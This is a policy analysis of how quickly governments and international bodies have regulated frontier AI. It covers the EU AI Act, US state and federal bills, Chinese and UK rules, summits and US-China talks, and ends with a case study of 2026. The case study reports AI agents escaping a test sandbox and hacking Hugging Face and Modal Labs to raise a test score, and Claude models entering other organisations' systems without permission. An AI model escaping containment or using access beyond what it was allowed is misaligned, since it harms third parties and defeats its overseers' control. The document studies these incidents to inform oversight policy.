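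Constantin cites lawyers who think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's powers. The exemption made sense in a law about products, since nobody expected a model in a laboratory to affect people outside it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports doubts among legal experts about how far the EU's powers extend. The Commission could answer that the duty to reduce systemic risk covers a model's whole development, at least once the company has put a model on the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the EU spent more than five years creating a power that doesn't cover the kind of incident OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the month before the power took effect.

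### The United States before the summer of 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set this up, and at the end of January 2024 the White House announced that developers had to report. Commerce proposed a permanent rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it.

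President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than fifteen months. The AI testing institute that the Commerce Department had set up in the same period survived, but the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and focused it more on national security and American competitiveness. The institute's staff and methods outlasted the legal duty to report, perhaps because both administrations had a use for people who could test models.

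California tried to go further than the federal government. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He said a law based on the cost and size of models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

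Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. A group of experts Newsom had asked for advice published their report in June, and in July Wiener added disclosure rules that drew on it. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 took a year, but California had already spent most of 2024 arguing about what such a law should contain, so the whole process took nearly two years counting from SB 1047.

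SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who warn of serious dangers. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of that size.

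New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, and only after legislators had agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

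Neither state can license a frontier model or block its release under these laws, which mostly meet the need for information. Their limited scope made them easier to pass, so their speed is weak evidence of how long a legislature would take to create a regulator with the power to stop a training run.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money and asked for a draft of a federal law that would preempt state rules. The order could not overturn any state law by itself; only Congress or the courts could do that. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Congress took up preemption again in bills in 2026.

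### China and the United Kingdom

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. It took comments for a month, issued the final measures with six other agencies in July, and put them into force on 15 August. Though fast, the consultation removed some of the draft's worst mistakes. The draft had required AI-generated material to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted models that companies don't offer to the public in China.

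In China, companies that offer the public a service that can influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. More than 300 generative AI services had registered by the end of 2024. A technical committee published detailed test requirements only in February 2024, six months after the measures took effect. The requirements listed 31 kinds of risk, most of them about political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights, and a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. Until they were published, officials used their own judgement about which services to approve, which left companies uncertain. The EU postponed its high-risk rules to spare companies that uncertainty.

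Later Chinese measures also deal with specific problems. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's data. In December 2025 the cyberspace regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. China addresses catastrophic risks such as loss of control mainly in a voluntary safety framework, so its four months show only how quickly it could regulate public chatbots, which its censors already knew how to supervise. The government has been much slower with a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its 2023 legislative plan but left it out of the 2025 plan.

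In the United Kingdom, the Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme, Labour said it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation" but did not name a bill. In June 2025 the press reported that ministers had delayed the law by at least a year to write a broader one that also covered copyright. The government had not published a draft by the end of 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has become one of the leading government testers of frontier models, but it relies on agreements with companies because no law lets it demand access.

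### Why some laws were faster

Executive branches act faster than legislatures. Officials issued the two quickest measures, Biden's reporting duty and China's rules on generative AI, without a legislative vote. But both relied on laws that legislatures had already passed. Biden used the Defense Production Act, and the Chinese regulators cited laws on cybersecurity and data. A government without a suitable law can't do this, which is a reason to pass a general enabling law before a crisis.

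Legislation isn't always slow either. California's legislature passed both of its frontier AI bills within about nine months of their introduction, and New York's passed its bill in three months. Governors caused much of the delay in both states. The EU amended its AI Act in eight months, even though it needed agreement between the Commission, the Parliament and 27 national governments.

Scope seems to matter more. SB 53 and RAISE apply to a handful of very large companies and mostly require them to disclose things they already know. The AI Act covers hiring, policing, credit, schools, medical devices and machinery as well as frontier models, and different ministries and lobbyists joined the negotiations for each subject. A European law on frontier models alone might have been quicker, though France, Germany and Italy would presumably still have resisted it. Colorado's experience also suggests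 that breadth slows a law down. In May 2024 the state passed a law on high-risk AI in many industries. In August 2025, six months before the law was due to apply, legislators voted to postpone it.

The AI Act offers the best comparison, because the same institutions passed all its parts on the same day. The rules for general-purpose models relied on a code that experts wrote in under a year, and the Commission could enforce them on schedule. The high-risk rules relied on standards that were still missing three years after the Commission asked for them, and they were delayed by 12 to 16 months. The two sets of rules also differ in other ways. Far more companies have to comply with the high-risk rules, and more of them wanted a delay. The code also gives companies less legal certainty than a standard would. According to Regulation 2026/1744, such codes have limited legal effect, and authorities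 do not presume that a company following one complies with the law, as they do with a harmonised standard.

Nobody yet has a reliable test for many of the dangers of frontier models, so waiting for a proper standard could take longer than the few years available. A code that regulators can replace as the science improves is probably the better choice, even if the first version is vague.

If a government introduced a frontier AI law in December 2026 and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, it could enforce the law by the end of 2027. At the EU's pace, enforcement would begin in August 2030 if the EU's process is counted from the Council's 2022 text, or in March 2032 if it is counted from the original proposal. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, in which case only the fastest of these laws would come close to being ready.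 If 99% automation of AI research arrives in 2032, Kwa's median forecast, even the slowest might be ready just in time.

### Speed and durability

Biden's reporting requirement was both the fastest American rule and the shortest-lived. Because he imposed it without Congress, Trump could remove it on his own. The next president could also revoke the December 2025 order against state laws in a day.

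Statutes are harder to remove. California's legislature would have to repeal SB 53, or Congress or a court would have to override it, which takes time and gives the law's supporters a chance to object. Companies also have more reason to hire compliance staff and build reporting systems if they expect a rule to outlast the next election. But the AI Act shows that legislators can deprive a statute of much of its force without repealing it, by repeatedly postponing its start. The Act was most vulnerable before its rules applied, when companies that had not yet spent money on compliance had the most to gain from a delay. Long transition periods, which are meant to make a law easier to follow, also give its opponents more time to change it.

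China's rules on generative AI are an exception to the pattern that rules made quickly are easily undone. Regulators produced them in four months and titled them "interim", but they remained in force for years while the government added to them. The same party has stayed in power and still supports what they do. Executive rules are easily undone mainly where power passes between parties that disagree about them, as it did in the United States in 2025.

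A government that wants to act quickly could issue an executive order that makes companies report at once, then ask the legislature to turn it into a statute before the next election. Biden's order was in force for almost fifteen months, but Congress did not pass such a law. The order may even have made a law seem less urgent, since companies were already reporting. California had more success by starting with legislation. Its first bill failed, but a weaker one passed. A new president can't revoke that law alone, but it leaves out the first bill's shutdown requirement, audits and most of its liability.

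## International talks and bodies on AI since 2023

A national AI law applies only to companies and data centres within that country's jurisdiction, so governments have also been negotiating with one another. Since 2023 they have mostly produced non-binding declarations of shared aims. They have also created several bodies to study and report on AI, and written one treaty that can bind the countries that ratify it. No international body can yet inspect a frontier developer or order it to stop training a model.

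### Four summits

In June 2023, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced the first AI Safety Summit, which met at Bletchley Park that November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose interim version came out in May 2024.

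At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit that each company would set for itself. Governments said they would work on shared limits, but the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused more on investment, jobs and access to AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the nonbinding Paris statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed another voluntary declaration.

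The companies' promises in Seoul probably mattered more than any of the declarations. Several leading developers published safety frameworks, which made it easier for California to require them in SB 53.

### The testing network and the Council of Europe treaty

In Seoul, ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members test the same model separately and compare results, which helps show whether a result reflects the model or just how someone ran the test. Belfield's proposed agency would grow out of this kind of work. But the network can't demand access to a model, and China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

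The only treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Its negotiators began drafting a convention on AI in April 2022, joined by the United States, Japan and other non-members. The Council adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, when the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

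The Council of Europe's convention on AI would do little to control advanced AI even if every signatory ratified it. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but lets them choose how to deal with the risks from private companies. It exempts national security and most research. The countries that join will report to one another, and the convention does not provide for inspectors or fines.

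### The United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a UN resolution on AI. According to Project Syndicate, the American one dealt with "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems and the Chinese one with helping countries build their AI capacity. Neither resolution created a new institution. That September, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, then took eleven months to settle the details.

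The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members assess the evidence but don't recommend policies. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against. The Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, lets governments, companies and researchers discuss AI governance but can't make rules.

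Shortly before the Dialogue met, an article in UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, called a comprehensive treaty unrealistic because AI is hard to define, measure and monitor. It said major powers had a better chance of agreeing on risk thresholds, testing standards and ways to report incidents.

American opposition may also change who has influence at the UN. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects China to gain influence within international organisations as the United States dismisses global AI governance, but thinks those organisations may matter less. China could then win votes on AI more easily, but in bodies that have no power over American companies.

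### What leaders said in September 2026

AI dominated the opening of the General Assembly in September 2026. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the UN panel warned on Monday 21 September that safeguards were "unravelling". That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running.

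On the same day, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which also cited AI systems that had got round testing safeguards. According to Stanciuc (2026), its supporters include the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. They asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

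On Tuesday UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

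Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, welcomed the calls but wanted something more practical. He proposed that every country license AI companies, make them liable for harm, forbid the most dangerous capabilities, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A country could do most of this without a treaty. But a small country that shut out a leading developer would mainly deprive its own citizens, so the threat would put more pressure on developers if large markets such as the EU made it together.

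Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical. A new secretary-general can keep AI on the agenda but has no power to overcome American opposition. The week's most concrete agreement came outside the UN, at a meeting between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping.

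### The United States and China in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Sun, 2026, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi restarted the government talks. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

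Unofficial U.S.–China contacts had continued in the meantime. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that research exchanges on AI survived Trump's return to office because foundations and universities ran them, whereas cooperation on climate had depended on presidents. To find subjects the two governments could usefully discuss, Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025) compared policy documents from both countries in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They found overlapping concerns, including about how transparent and reliable AI systems are.

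The US and China had more contact, but their positions did not move closer. Brookings titled its briefing guide for a July dialogue *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026). In September, ABC News reported that each country saw the other as the problem (*A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

Three days after rejecting international governance at the UN, Trump agreed with Xi to set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither would restrain AI development and neither comes with enforcement or verification. Lonergan compares them to the Cold War's confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that made accidents and misunderstandings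 less likely. They could still be valuable. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt warning might stop Chinese officials from mistaking the incident for a deliberate attack.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

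Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying they agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither government could easily verify the other's compliance. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called in more general terms for AI to remain under human control.

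Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the rapprochement as fragile. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

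The dialogue's supporters disagree about how ambitious it should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and put modest limits on American capabilities. Brookings disagrees with that goal. Limits on capabilities would improve safety more than a hotline would, but both governments would find them much harder to accept because they see AI as a source of national power.

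### Whether restraint would be rational

Two law professors, Martin and Kelly (2026), argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. China-US Focus instead describes relations between the two as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares the situation to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Each hunter does best by cooperating, but only if the other cooperates too.

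As *A Theory of International AI Coordination* explains, the game that two countries are playing depends on their payoffs. Suppose that each country values mutual restraint at 4, winning a race at 5, a tied race at 2 and losing at 0. Suppose also that any race has a probability *r* of ending in a loss of control over AI, which is worth 0 to everybody. The United States would then get these average payoffs:

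| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4 | 0 |
| US races | 5 × (1 − *r*) | 2 × (1 − *r*) |

If *r* is below 20%, the United States does better by racing whatever China does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 20%, it becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is best for both countries but either would still race if it expected the other to. If *r* is 25%, the United States should hold back only if it is at least 86% sure that China will. At 40%, it needs to be only about 55% sure.

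The numbers are invented, but they show how much the case for restraint depends on leaders' beliefs about the risk. If Chinese leaders put the risk at 40% and American leaders put it at 10%, the United States would race and China would have to follow. Bessent said that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests that his government worries more about losing the race than about the risks of racing.

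Distrust between the U.S. and China is a problem even if both governments are frightened. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, agrees that restraint is rational only if each side is confident the other is constrained too, and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, the countries would not need to trust each other, but they would still need time to get the checks working.

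National advantage is harder to deal with, because a freeze would suit the country in front. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In the example above, if China valued a freeze at 3 instead of 4, it would prefer mutual restraint to winning only if *r* were above 40%. Lawfare had earlier published the argument that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, since both powers could then get transformative AI at about the same time and keep the existing balance. By that reasoning, American chip controls give the United States something to bargain with, but they also make a freeze less attractive to China by keeping it behind.

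### Using the law that already exists

Lawyers can act before the two powers agree on a treaty. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology executives' warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Hongju Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under Barack Obama.

Under an existing rule that could help, a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. The rule dates from 1949, when the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters. A government that knew a local company's models kept breaking into foreign computers might therefore have a duty to act. Lawyers could help governments agree on what that duty requires, such as testing models before release or warning the countries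 affected.

This would save years of negotiation, but the rule covers harm that crosses a border, not the training of a dangerous model. It would also be hard to enforce, because neither the United States nor China accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction.

### How fast international bodies have started work

The table counts from the first formal decision to the first meeting or publication, or to the end of 2025 for the convention.

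| Body or agreement | Decision | First result | Time | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit | Announcement, June 2023 | Declaration, November 2023 | 5 months | Declare shared aims |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Bletchley, November 2023 | Interim report, May 2024 | 6 months | Report on the science |
| Network of testing institutes | Seoul, May 2024 | First meeting, November 2024 | 6 months | Compare tests |
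| UN Global Dialogue | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | First meeting, July 2026 | 1 year 10 months | Hold discussions |
| Council of Europe convention | First drafting session, April 2022 | Adoption, May 2024; not in force by the end of 2025 | At least 3 years 8 months | Bind countries that ratify it |

A government can arrange an international meeting in about half a year, while at the UN it takes closer to two years. These times are a poor guide to how long a binding agreement on frontier AI would take, because countries gave up almost nothing by attending a summit or sending scientists to a panel. Even the Council of Europe's convention leaves out the subjects on which they have the most to lose.

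The early bodies could still settle some practical questions for stronger ones, such as which tests to trust and what counts as a serious incident. The US-China alert channel will show fairly soon whether the two governments can settle such questions. They agreed to set up the channel in September, but nearly two months later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

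## A case study: the US response to AI incidents and warnings, July to December 2026

Most frontier AI developers are American, so the United States could regulate them without waiting for a treaty. Events in the second half of 2026 tested how quickly it would act once people became alarmed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies.

| Date in 2026 | Days after disclosure | Companies and their staff | Federal government |
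|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 0 | OpenAI discloses the breach | |
| 23 July | 2 | | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| By 28 July | 7 | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | |
| 18 August | 28 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | |
| 20 September | 61 | OpenAI stops training its most capable models until 1 October | |
| 29 September | 70 | Six companies sign a safety accord | Trump signs the accord; Senate talks on a bill have stalled |
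| 3 November | 105 | | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| 19 November | 121 | | House members publish plans for two AI safety bills |
| 30 November | 132 | Anthropic delays training its next model | |
| 7 December | 139 | | Senator Elissa Slotkin calls for a pause and a joint committee |

### The breach and the letter

Alarm had been growing since the spring. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces it to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. It also said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

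In the July breach, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They did it to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. Meta disclosed a similar testing incident in August, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

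About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society might need more time, that slowing down alone would put any company or country at too great a disadvantage, and that nobody yet had the means to slow everyone down together. Radical optionality rests on much the same reasoning.

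Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter, with a higher share among the best-known researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. This required little of them, because the signatories were asking the government to do the work. It was still unusual for so many people in an industry to ask for a way to restrain it.

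Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter played down the danger. He doubted that better security and oversight would help much against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. Other critics saw any preparation for a coordinated slowdown as a step towards international tyranny.

### OpenAI's pauses and the September resignations

Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. On 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days.

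*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes OpenAI made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

Only OpenAI could have made these changes so quickly, because an outside regulator would first have had to learn how its systems worked. But the September incident came two months after the company disclosed the July breach, so its earlier precautions had not been enough. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start again.

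Some employees decided that working inside the companies was no longer the right way to make AI safe. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

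On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. If many left, the companies would lose some of the people most likely to argue for the next pause.

### The White House accord

In mid-September President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Johnson and Trump were nevertheless summoning AI leaders to the White House.

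On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards that companies should set up:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
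- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. Banks have similar layers of internal control, but a bank supervisor can inspect those controls and punish a bank if they fail. The accord's text acknowledges that governments may eventually want to turn the measures into law.

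Campaigners had already said that promises of this kind would not be enough. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They warned that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow (ARI, 2026). The administration did not rely only on voluntary promises. It has also been using an unpublished framework for frontier models, which Conner (2026) calls a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

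### What the federal bills would let government do

Members of Congress were working on several AI safety proposals in these months. The proposals differed most on who could stop a dangerous model and whether states could keep stricter laws.

| Proposal | Main new federal powers | State laws | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Set minimum safety rules, license outside verifiers, suspend a model in an emergency | Preempts state rules on the same subjects | In the House; revised summary published in November |
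| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Require safety frameworks and incident reports, stop a model in an emergency | States may go further | Outline published; no bill text yet |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Have the Energy Department test advanced models | Not a main subject | In the Senate; not passed |
| Lieu-Moran bill | Require a "kill switch", order a shutdown | Not a main subject | In the House; not passed |
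| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | Demand proof of reasonable precautions, block a release | Would preempt | No text published by the time the talks stalled |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and have revenue above $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time.

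If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, whereas an auditor's report under the accord goes to the board. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only if the secretary made a fresh finding. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. To challenge an order, a company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court.

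OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under the bill, which counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident. The bill also explicitly covers internal use, so it avoids the dispute over research that the EU's AI Office now faces. An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The secretary would have had to show that the model could cause far more harm than it had in the breach, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

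The breach did not cause the FRONTIER Act, although Trahan and Obernolte announced the bill on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, and introduced it two days later. The bill grew out of a wider proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft of that proposal on 4 June. The sponsors therefore went from draft to bill in seven weeks, which the online essay *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress.

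The June draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that preemption under the July bill would start at once and never expire, while a market of competent auditors would take years to develop. Trahan's summary says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Companies might therefore go for a time without either the state duties or a working federal replacement. The July bill also dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that employees could still report a danger to the government but might lose their jobs for it.

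Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported.

The SAFE AI Act outline came out the same day, with sponsors from both parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks, outside checks, fines, and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said this would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. It also makes the proposal easier for many safety campaigners to support, but less appealing to companies that want one national rulebook.

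Two narrower bills deal with testing and shutdowns. One, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department run a programme to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and he wanted to make sure it continued. The other, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considered capable of catastrophic harm. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach, so in this case the incident clearly influenced the bill, or at least the case for it.

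The breach also led some members to seek changes to existing bills. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor of the act, sought to add rules on containing models. Subramanyam also wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. At the start of that month, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after 23 July.

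### Nineteen days in the Senate

Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. By 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the negotiators could introduce a bill before the election.

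The terms under discussion were fairly strong. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask them to prove they were taking reasonable steps. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

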